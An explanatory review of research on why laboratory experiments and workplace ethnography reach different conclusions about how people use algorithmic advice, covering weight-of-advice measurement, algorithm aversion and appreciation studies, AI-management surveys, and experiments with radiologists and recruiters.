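# Why laboratory experiments and workplace ethnography disagree about algorithm use

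## What are the two kinds of study, and where do they disagree?

Many organizations give their staff software that produces a score, forecast, recommendation or draft, and leave the final decision to a person. Radiologists, judges, loan officers and news editors all work this way. This output is called algorithmic advice. Psychologists have mostly studied what people do with it in laboratories and online surveys, while sociologists and organization scholars have mostly watched people at work. The two groups have reached different conclusions, so a hospital or bank considering such a tool can find published support for opposite predictions of what its staff will do with it.

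### The terms, in one decision

Suppose a loan officer reads an application and is leaning towards refusing it. The bank's software then shows a score and a recommendation to approve. The officer approves the loan and signs.

Reliance here means that the score changed the officer's mind. An officer who meant to approve from the start agrees with the software without relying on it, although the signed form looks the same. Signing the refusal despite the score would have been an override. Adoption happens first when the bank installs the tool, and again if the officer makes a habit of consulting it. Judging whether the officer or the software did well also requires a ground truth, an answer to treat as correct. Here that is whether the borrower repays, which the bank may not learn for years and never learns about an applicant it turned away.

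Algorithm aversion means using or valuing advice less because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is at least as accurate as the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model forecast, and so seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

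Algorithm appreciation is the reverse, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, introduced the term after finding that people moved further toward a number when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when the same number was labelled as coming from people. The two papers don't quite contradict each other, though writers often cite them as if they do. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for an all-or-nothing choice, and their main result concerns people who had seen the model make mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts from either source picked the model more often than the human.

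### What each method records

In a vignette study, people read a description of a situation and say what they would think, feel or do in it. A researcher interested in the loan officer might ask participants to imagine that their bank has introduced a scoring tool, and then to rate how far they would trust it. Half of them could read that the score comes from an algorithm and half that it comes from a senior colleague, so that any systematic difference in the ratings is due to that wording. The method costs little to run and can be used to study jobs and tools that do not exist yet. It records attitudes and intentions, but participants make no actual loans.

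In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant makes an estimate, sees advice and may revise the estimate. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Half were then told that an algorithm had estimated 163 pounds, and half were told that the same estimate came from a group of earlier participants. Everyone guessed again, and an accurate final answer earned entry into a raffle for $10. The experimenter usually records the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved from the first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. This measures behavior rather than opinion, and because both groups see the same number, the quality of the advice cannot explain a difference between them. But the guess takes only a minute or two, and the participant makes it with no colleagues in the room and no one to answer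 to afterwards.

Workplace ethnography means observing people at work over a long period, usually combined with interviews and documents. An ethnographer in the loan office would note whether the officer looks at the score before or after making up their mind, what the officer tells a supervisor about it, and what happens on a busy day. For *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin studied web newsrooms and criminal courts this way. In both places Christin found a gap between the intended and actual effects of the algorithms, which sociologists call decoupling. Staff also limited the algorithms' effect on their daily work by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers or criticizing the tools openly, which Christin calls buffering. Ethnography records what people do in their own setting, but it has no control group, so the ethnographer cannot say how the same officer would have decided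 the same case without the score.

### Where the findings part

The disagreement has no single direction. It depends on whether the algorithm advises the worker or manages the worker.

Experimenters often find that people move toward a decision aid's advice, sometimes further than they would toward a human adviser's. Ethnographers often find professionals who ignore the tool or accept its output without scrutiny. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, saw one or the other among radiologists in two of the three hospital departments they studied. A radiologist who drops a first opinion and accepts the software's answer without reflection would have the highest possible weight of advice in a laboratory experiment, but the ethnographers count the same conduct as a failure to use the tool properly.

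With management by AI, where software evaluates, schedules or pays people, the pattern flips. People who imagine such a manager dislike the idea, and people who have one are often more favorable. The fullest statement of this comes from Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, who compare vignette studies with case studies. Their "case study" is a wider category than ethnography. It covers any study of workers whose company already uses AI management, whether the researchers worked by survey, interview, text analysis or observation. They list four inconsistencies:

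| Subject | People imagining an AI manager | Workers in case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feelings | Reluctant to share them | Can be quite comfortable disclosing emotions to a computer |
| Autonomy | Expect to lose it, along with intrinsic motivation | Sometimes notice no loss, or feel empowered |
| Evaluation | Doubt that AI could judge them properly | Willing to cede control and to trust the procedure as fair |
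| Commitment | Expect to feel less committed to the job | Can be more productive |

The last row compares two different things, commitment and productivity. A worker whose pace is set by software may well produce more while feeling less committed. Reactions in the case studies are also mixed. Dong and colleagues note that favorable reactions appear particularly where the AI manager makes fair decisions, takes workers' own experience into account or works under a human superior's oversight.

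### Biases on both sides

Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in opposite directions. They argue that vignette studies come out too negative because people overestimate how strongly and how long they will feel something, and underestimate how well they will adapt. Most participants have never had an AI manager, so they draw on press coverage, which is mostly grim and often about Amazon warehouses. They may also replace the hard question of how they would feel after living with the change with the easier one of how they feel about switching now, which favors whatever they already have.

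On this account, case studies make AI management look better than it is. Researchers can only visit companies that have already installed it, which tend to be in the sectors that suit it best, and can only talk to workers who took the job or stayed in it. Workers who fear for their jobs may exaggerate their satisfaction because they suspect the boss will see their answers. Case studies also usually lack a comparable group of workers under human managers.

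This explanation is plausible for management, particularly where the evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires. It is less convincing when an ethnographer watches for months, because feigning satisfaction for that long is harder than doing so for an hour's interview. It also doesn't explain the disagreement about decision aids, where field researchers report less favorable attitudes than experimenters do. If studying real workplaces generally made algorithms look better than they are, the radiologists observed at work should have seemed more willing to use them than the experimental participants guessing weights.

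One of the paper's own two studies, a survey of 488 UK citizens, shows how strong the imagined dislike is. In it, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, compared with 34.5% for AI assistants and 29.6% for AI co-workers. When the AI manager's task was to understand personal feelings, 73% were averse. Acceptance of AI managers correlated only weakly with the belief that they would do the job competently (r = 0.15). It had much stronger negative correlations with the expectation of losing autonomy (r = −0.46) and of having no channel for appeal (r = −0.43).

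The other was an experiment with 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers learned that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken a 100-item personality test seriously, then filled in the test, which took about 15 minutes. A verdict of "serious" earned a $1.30 bonus. The next day, 363 of the workers returned to hear the verdict, which the experimenters had reversed for half.

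Whether the manager was an algorithm or a researcher made no significant difference to anything measured. Under the algorithm, 63.9% of workers did the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. Motivation, perceived fairness and willingness to take a similar job again were also much the same. Serious workers who lost the bonus felt about equally unfairly treated under either manager. In a Bayesian analysis, the performance data were about 26 times as likely if the manager made no difference as if it did, which is stronger evidence of no effect on performance than a non-significant result alone.

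The "AI manager", though, was a script that ran three fixed checks on the answers, such as flagging people whose responses hardly varied. The researcher in the other group applied the same three checks. The script did not assign work, set a pace or watch anyone. The groups differed in who the workers believed was judging them, so this was a labelling experiment with paid workers.

### What a crowd-work platform can settle

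Such a platform removes the two problems that Dong and colleagues worry about most. The workers have experienced the manager rather than having to imagine it, and they have little reason to flatter it because they are anonymous and gone the next day. Random assignment supplies the missing control group. This is good evidence on the narrow question of whether knowing that an algorithm will judge a short task changes how people do it or how fair they find the result.

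The experiment lacked the long-term commitment, shared office and career stakes of a real job, and the authors doubt that the result carries over straightforwardly to dispatch centers, ride-hailing or office work. Mechanical Turk workers are also younger and better educated than American workers in general. The null result fell between the negative results of the vignette studies and the positive results of the case studies, but that does not prove both were biased. Fifteen minutes of personality items may simply be a third situation with its own result. Nobody in the experiment received advice, so it does not help resolve the half of the disagreement that concerns decision aids.

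A follow-up by an overlapping team shows why one null result supports only a narrow conclusion. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 players make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, in three ten-minute rounds, with pay that depended on a manager's rating. An AI manager built on human-defined rules paid 40% less than the human managers did, with no detectable loss of motivation or sense of fairness. A second AI manager, trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, paid 60% less, and players' motivation and sense of fairness fell. The experiment could not separate the effect of the deeper pay cut from that of the different rating method. Either way, players' reactions depended on how the manager treated them, and could not have been predicted just from knowing it was an AI.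 The players could not talk to one another, so the experiment could not produce the collective resistance that field researchers have reported in real companies.

### Candidate explanations

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different quantities. How far a guess moves toward 163 pounds and how often a radiologist opens a tool don't necessarily rise and fall together, and both measurements can be right about the same person. Most of the experimental evidence concerns stated reactions. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, pools 440 effects from two decades of experiments on consumers and finds a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. According to the *Descriptive Statistics* published with it, only 15.2% of the effects measure behavior and 4.8% come from field settings.

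The meta-analysis describes resistance to AI as "often an artifact of how researchers study it", and reports that effects shrink as studies become more realistic overall. The pattern is weaker for individual features of realism, such as field settings. Average aversion was 0.25 in field settings and 0.21 elsewhere, a difference well within chance. Because the comparison includes just 21 field effects, its uncertainty is larger than the average aversion itself, and whether field settings change aversion remains an open question.

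The two kinds of study also differ in their participants and stakes. Most experiments recruit members of the public, who lose at most a small bonus if they are wrong, whereas the loan officer is trained, signs the form and has a reputation to protect. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This suggests that expertise alone may explain some of the difference between laboratory and hospital findings.

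The tasks differ as well as the people. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin, Lu and colleagues, finds that people favor AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment (by 0.27 standard deviations), and otherwise prefer humans (by 0.50). Guessing a weight plausibly meets both conditions, but most people see a need for personal treatment when they are being managed. So the difference in tasks explains some of the apparent clash between advice experiments and vignettes about AI managers. It would not explain why radiologists ignore a tool built for the kind of pattern-spotting that people expect software to do well.

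The remaining difference is the surroundings. *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) reports an advice experiment in which ten specialist dental clinicians diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs before and after seeing an AI's classification. The clinicians barely moved toward the AI's answers, with a weight of advice of 0.10 for one version of the interface and 0.14 for the other. In interviews afterwards, they objected to the set-up. "We don't actually work this way", a senior clinician said. There was no patient, so the clinicians couldn't ask about things they normally would, such as braces, smoking and age. Participants also expected to consult such a tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, but the experiment gave them one case after another and showed them the AI's answer every time.

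## What do advice-taking experiments measure and find?

The dental clinicians who moved barely a tenth of the way toward an AI's diagnosis were in a judge-advisor experiment. Experiments of this kind provide the best-known evidence for algorithm appreciation, while the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from all-or-nothing choices between a model's forecasts and a person's. Much of the conflict between the two sets of findings comes from arithmetic and from what the researchers compared the algorithm with.

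### One trial, step by step

A participant estimates that 100 people visited a small museum yesterday. The screen then shows advice from an algorithm, which has estimated 140. The participant can keep 100, switch to 140 or enter any other number, and settles on 110. Many experimenters pay participants for the accuracy of their final answer, to give them a reason to use advice they think is good.

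The experimenter then calculates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and then answers 110, the score is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.25. The final answer is a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on the advice and three quarters on the first estimate. A participant who keeps the first estimate scores 0, and one who switches to the advice scores 1. An override rate is cruder because it would count the 110 only as a departure from the advice.

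Whether 0.25 is low depends on how good the advice is. If the advice comes from one randomly chosen person who knows no more than the participant, averaging the two estimates generally gives the most accurate answer, so the ideal weight is 0.5. In the earlier research that Logg and colleagues review, people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 346 effects from 17,296 participants, reports a weight of 32% when the description of the advisor suggests low quality, 37% when it is neutral and 48% when it suggests high quality. People therefore underuse human advice too, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice is not evidence of algorithm aversion unless it is compared with the weight people give the same advice from a person.

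### Where the formula breaks down

If the participant's first guess already matches the advice of 140, the denominator is zero and the trial has no score. A first guess close to the advice can produce an extreme score. Someone who starts at 138, sees 140 and ends on 143 gets a weight of 2.5. Moving away from the advice produces a negative score, so someone who starts at 100 and ends on 90 gets −0.25. Researchers usually truncate such values. Logg and colleagues set everything above 1 to 1 and everything below 0 to 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with AI and human advisors, did much the same and also dropped trials in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast. These steps keep a few extreme ratios from dominating the mean, but truncation gives a participant who distrusts the advice enough to move away from it the same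 score as one who ignored it.

Such decisions affected the estimates in the same experiment. Advice from a human expert had a mean weight of 0.44 by the usual formula, but 0.55 when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the revisions at once. This fit minimizes squared errors, so trials with a wide gap between forecast and advice count for much more. The confidence interval around 0.55 runs from 0.37 to 0.71, so the two figures are compatible. But the difference of 0.11 is about as large as some effects that researchers in this field report as findings.

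*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze et al., 2015) found that people give advice less weight when it is very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Two experiments can therefore produce different averages from similar people just because the advice was at different distances from their estimates.

They also found that advice with a weight of zero can still have an effect. When the advice was close to their own estimate, participants often kept their number but became more confident in it. Confidence also rose in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, where participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely their guess was to be within 10 pounds of the truth. The average rating rose from 71 to 80 after advice labelled as an algorithm's, and from 71 to 75 after the same advice labelled as other people's. A wavering loan officer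 who signs confidently after seeing a score that matches their own view would therefore count as unaffected by the score.

The last defect is the most serious for predicting behavior at work, because the same mean weight can describe very different behavior. Four people who each move a quarter of the way toward the advice have a mean weight of 0.25, and so do three people who ignore the advice and one who adopts it completely. In a bank, the first pattern would mean that all the officers adjust their judgment partway toward the score, and the second that one officer in four relies on the score entirely while the others ignore it.

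### Decline, adopt or compromise

Weights of advice typically cluster at 0 and 1, with the rest spread out between them. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore treats advice-taking as two steps. People first decide, with little effort, whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then make the harder judgment of how far to move.

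The statistical version is known as a dual hurdle model. One equation (a multinomial logistic regression) estimates the probability of each of the three responses from predictors such as the label on the advice or its distance from the first estimate. Another (a beta regression) estimates how far the compromisers move. The mean weight is then made up as follows:

mean weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

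For the four people who each move a quarter of the way, this is 0 + (1 × 0.25). For the three refusers and one adopter, it is 0.25 + 0.

Himmelstein and Budescu ran the model on Logg and colleagues' data and found that the algorithm label affected whether people took the advice at all and whether they took it whole. People who averaged the advice with their own estimate gave it about the same weight with or without the label, so algorithm appreciation did not come from everyone moving slightly closer to the advice.

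How often people decline advice, compromise or adopt it fully varies a great deal between studies. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A published mean could come from any of these mixtures, so readers need the distribution of responses to tell which one produced it.

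### Betting on the model or on oneself

Dietvorst and colleagues did not use weight of advice. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read a short file on each applicant, which included test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the applicant's eventual performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's percentile from the same information.

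The participants were in four groups. One watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Another made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then faced ten more applicants and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

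The model was not especially accurate, but it did better than the participants. Among people who saw both the model's predictions and their own, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and they missed by 27. Betting on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. Even so, seeing the model's predictions made people less willing to use it.

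The pattern recurred in three more studies. Two used a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Participants' errors on this task were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the paper's five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less willing to use the model after seeing its forecasts, although in the smaller airline study this drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

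Dietvorst and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a model's. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it, while seeing the less accurate human forecasts clearly lowered confidence in them in only one. Expectations probably contributed. In the larger airline study, the control group thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They also overestimated their own forecasts, expecting to get 17 right and getting 2.

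Some participants in that study thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect predictions. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had, so a belief that only a human could be exactly right does not fully explain the choices. A majority of both groups still bet on the model, which the word "aversion" tends to obscure. Participants made this choice only once, so the studies cannot show whether people who abandon a model come back to it with repeated use.

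In another of the studies, some participants earned their dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles, a much easier target. They chose the model less often than participants with a stricter target. They were about as confident in the model but more confident in themselves, which suggests that the choice depends on how people see themselves as well as how they see the model.

### The same number with two labels

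In Logg and colleagues' labelling experiments, the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which let them describe it truthfully as coming either from people or from a (very simple) algorithm. They made the comparison on several tasks:

| Task | Participants | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
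| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with a student-age sample | 154 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The 154 participants in the last row include a third group, who could choose their advisor before seeing any advice. In that group, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

The results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, and offered a prize for predicting the outcome. On average, the researchers expected participants to rely more on the advice labeled as human, by 0.14, but participants relied less on it, by about the same amount.

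In a further experiment, 671 participants showed appreciation for the algorithm but still gave its advice too little weight. They were told exactly where the advice came from: either one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, or an algorithm that drew on the estimates of all 314. The ideal weights are 0.5 for the single person and 1 for the algorithm, because an average of 314 guesses is much more reliable than one more guess. The actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34, so participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person but fell much further short of the ideal. A psychologist comparing the two sources would report appreciation, while a manager judging how well staff used the algorithm would see underuse.

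The effect shrank in two cases. One was when people chose between the model's estimate and their own. An experiment used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but gave no feedback on performance, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

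The other exception was the experienced forecasters, 70 people who worked in US national security. They and 301 members of the public recruited online answered four questions. One was about the photograph, and the rest asked for the probability of future events, such as the United Kingdom formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals heavily discounted both, and discounting the algorithmic advice made them less accurate.

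This evidence about expertise is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The accuracy result rests on three events, and the two samples differed in much besides expertise (for example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men). Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis also found that the professionals, like the public, were more likely to adopt advice whole when it came from an algorithm, so the label apparently made some difference even to people who took little advice from anyone.

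### How much of the conflict is real

The same opinion of a model can add to the evidence for algorithm appreciation in one experiment and for aversion in another. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best answer would put 40% of the weight on the model and 60% on their own view. In a judge-advisor experiment, they move 40% of the way toward the model, which is further than people usually move toward human advice, so their response adds to the evidence for appreciation. If they must instead choose one source for all ten forecasts, they choose their own judgment, which adds to the evidence for aversion.

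The results depend as much on what the algorithm is compared with as on how its use is measured. Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with another person, while Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared it with the participant. The drop from 88% to 66% shows that this change alone can reduce use of the algorithm, even before participants have seen it make a mistake. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's ordinary overconfidence in their own judgment.

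The results also depend on who the human advisor is. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the human advisor was an expert, and the algorithm had no advantage: the mean weights were 0.44 for the expert and 0.41 for a personal AI. Perhaps people take the word "algorithm" as a sign of quality, since the weight of 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found in the photograph experiment is close to the 48% of the way that people generally move toward advice from anyone who sounds competent.

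None of this explains away the effect of seeing mistakes. In one of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between the model's forecasts and another participant's instead of their own, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies that measured weight of advice after showing participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect. They expected this feedback to produce aversion but found appreciation instead. Participants discounted identical advice less when they believed it came at least partly from an algorithm.

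That suggests the all-or-nothing choice causes some of the aversion. But the finding doesn't overturn the 2015 result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the model's mistakes with people who had not, whereas Darrah and colleagues compared two labels among people who had all received feedback. Seeing mistakes could lower the weight people give an algorithm's advice and still leave it above the weight they give a person's.

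### What the pooled studies add

*AI aversion or appreciation?*, the meta-analysis that traces the mixed results to differences in the task, covers 82,078 participants and includes both papers. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seems in each setting and how much the task calls for personal treatment. AI seems capable of forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting, and neither task calls for much personal treatment. On tasks like these, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

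Both conditions seem to be necessary, since the preference for humans was about as strong when one was unmet as when both were. In an analysis that excludes eight outliers, that preference was 0.43 where AI seemed capable but the task called for personal treatment, 0.47 where the task was impersonal but AI seemed less capable, and 0.36 where neither condition was met.

These averages don't reliably predict the result in any single case. Even for the tasks that suit AI best, the supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67, the range in which four out of five new studies should fall. A hospital or bank that picked an ideal task could still find mild aversion among its staff.

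The meta-analysis also found appreciation to be more pronounced in attitudes than in behavior, so people probably rely on AI advice less than their favorable opinions suggest. Appreciation was also stronger when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. Most of Logg and colleagues' comparisons use separate groups, although their participants also preferred the algorithm when they could choose between two advisors.

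A meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* sorts studies by the participant's role. It finds that bystanders, who evaluate advice without having to act on it, show no significant preference between AI and human advice, while decision-makers, who must accept or reject it, generally prefer human advice. For example, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a person but are more likely to adopt the person's plan.

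The preference for human advice weakens when a decision has little personal relevance, and guessing a stranger's weight has very little. That may explain the apparent conflict with Logg and colleagues, whose participants had to act on the advice and still favored the algorithm. It is hard to say how personally relevant a lending decision is to the loan officer, because the officer makes the decision but most of the consequences fall on the applicant.

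### When the person knows something the algorithm does not

In the photograph experiment, the advice was one pound off the true answer, and participants had no information that could have improved on it. The more weight they gave the advice, the better they did. People at work often have information that the software lacks, and the right weight to give its advice then varies from case to case.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they have useful knowledge of their own. The paper calls this naive advice weighting.

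Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The manager predicts 140 for the first, on a hunch, and 200 for the second, because a nearby school has promised to buy an extra 100 and the software has no record of it. The manager should accept the software's prediction for the first product and keep their own for the second. A manager who splits the difference both times predicts 120 and 150, which is 20 too high and 50 too low if the better predictions prove right. The usual summary figure, the mean weight of advice, would not reveal this mistake, because it is 0.5 whether the manager gives the software full weight in one case and none in the other or half weight in both.

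In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information and not closely enough when they had none. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Showing participants which features the algorithm took into account, without revealing how it worked, cut the error by 25%. Another intervention cut it by 34% by discouraging averaging and having people use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's number. In the shop, that would mean starting from 100 and adding the school's order. The manager can do this only if it is clear which facts the software has already counted.

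## Do real stakes, expert participants and repeated use change the laboratory result?

The simplest explanation for the gap between laboratory and workplace findings is that most experiments used amateurs with little to lose, who made only a few quick decisions. If so, researchers could close the gap in the laboratory by recruiting professionals, raising the stakes and letting people use the algorithm for longer. Several teams have made one or more of these changes, and repeated use has produced the clearest reversal of the laboratory result.

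### Grave consequences and small payments

A decision can have high stakes because it matters greatly to someone or because the person making it has a lot to lose, and often only one of these is true. For example, a loan officer who turns down a sound applicant may cause a family to lose its house, even though the officer loses nothing personally.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, varied how much the decision seemed to matter while keeping the participant's payment the same. They asked 143 students at a German university to play a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Each student made this choice for one of six services. Three of these were driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files,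 where a failure could ruin or end someone's life. The stakes were lower for matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather, since the worst result would usually be a dull date, a bland meal or getting wet.

Students earned €4 if the service they chose succeeded, whether it was the algorithm or the experts. A draw from a pack of ten cards decided whether it succeeded. Seven cards won for the algorithm and six for the experts, so nobody had reason to doubt the odds. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average.

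In the serious scenarios, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% in the others. Students also rated the gravity of their scenario from 0 to 10, and each extra point lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by 3.9%. The published version, *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), gives a reason to expect the opposite. People put more thought into tasks they consider important, so if aversion were only a gut reaction, it should fade as the gravity rises.

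The result suggests that people may resist an algorithm that reads scans more than one that guesses weights, which would bring laboratory findings closer to those from hospitals. But with only about 70 students in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and a true gap of anywhere from 4 to 36 percentage points would fit the data. The scenarios also differ in familiarity as well as seriousness, since people are used to software that forecasts the weather or suggests a date, but few have seen it assess a criminal file. And no real patient was affected, so a student who felt that humans should handle grave matters could act on that feeling at a cost of 40 cents.

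Filiz and colleagues did not test whether more money would change the choice. They suggest an experiment in which success pays more in the serious scenarios, but they expect that paying €8 instead of €4 would make little difference.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on expertise. Its participants were 227 professional radiologists hired through companies that provide remote X-ray reading. They diagnosed patients from a set of 324 past cases, on an interface much like the one they normally use.

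The researchers gave radiologists a chest X-ray either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI gave a probability for each possible condition. In one version of the experiment, radiologists assessed the same patient under all four arrangements, at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

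The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did adjust their own probability estimates toward the AI's predictions. This improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

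Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources and inferred two mistakes from it. The first, automation neglect, is giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. The second, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence even though it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist examined.

A simplified version of the model, for a case that starts at even odds, is:

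log(final odds) = log(own odds) + w × log(AI's odds)

Here w is the weight on the AI. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a lung and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also arrives at 3 to 1. If its evidence were entirely separate, the radiologist should give it full weight (w = 1), which multiplies the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI has detected the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and 75% is still right. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence but gives it half weight (w = 0.5) ends at about 5.2 to 1, or 84%.

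Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if people only underweighted the AI, its help would still improve their diagnoses, though by less than it could. But treating overlapping evidence as separate can make a diagnosis worse than if there were no AI. In the example, persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more would move the answer from 84% toward 90%, further from the correct 75%. So a hospital that trained its staff to overcome algorithm aversion could make some diagnoses worse.

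The researchers also worked out how cases should be assigned, given the cost of radiologists' time. Most should go either to a radiologist working without the AI or to the AI alone. Many more would go to a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists correctly combined the AI's assessment with their own.

The experiment had no comparison group of lay people reading the same X-rays, so it cannot show the effect of training. But it shows that being a radiologist is not enough to make someone disregard an AI. So when professionals in a hospital department ignore their software, as Lebovitz and colleagues observed, something about the tool or the department must be contributing.

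### Recruiters with a better algorithm

Professionals can also pay too little attention to a case because the software is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 experienced recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The study randomly assigned each recruiter to receive recommendations from a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and recruiters knew which type they had.

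The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. Recruiters had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone, so Dell'Acqua could score each decision against a test result, which is a clearer ground truth than most hiring studies have.

Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with lower-quality AI put in more effort and got better at working with it over time.

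Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking an application takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. If the AI's signal leaves a recruiter 70% sure about a candidate, checking is worthwhile, because it yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 0.7. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 90% sure, following it without checking yields 0.9, which is more than 0.8. The recruiter would therefore be wrong one time in ten with the better AI, but never with the weaker one, because they would check its recommendations.

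In this model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because recruiters always check, and when the AI is perfect, but it is lower in between. This result depends on recruiters finding the right answer whenever they check. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real recruiters don't, but they still have an incentive to stop checking. The recruiter in the example is acting sensibly from their own point of view. The employer, who wants the right candidate and doesn't do the checking, loses.

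Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, however, because anyone who blindly followed the perfect AI would have made no mistakes. The results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves. Their judgment improved on the weaker AI's advice but introduced errors when the AI was perfect. With the higher-quality AI, they did worse than their inexperienced colleagues.

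The software in Dell'Acqua's experiment also recorded what recruiters opened and how long they spent, so Dell'Acqua could distinguish those who had stopped reading the applications from those who had weighed the advice and agreed. Ethnographers have seen the same lack of scrutiny among radiologists, so an experiment that records this much detail can reproduce at least that part of workplace behavior.

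### When experience stops helping

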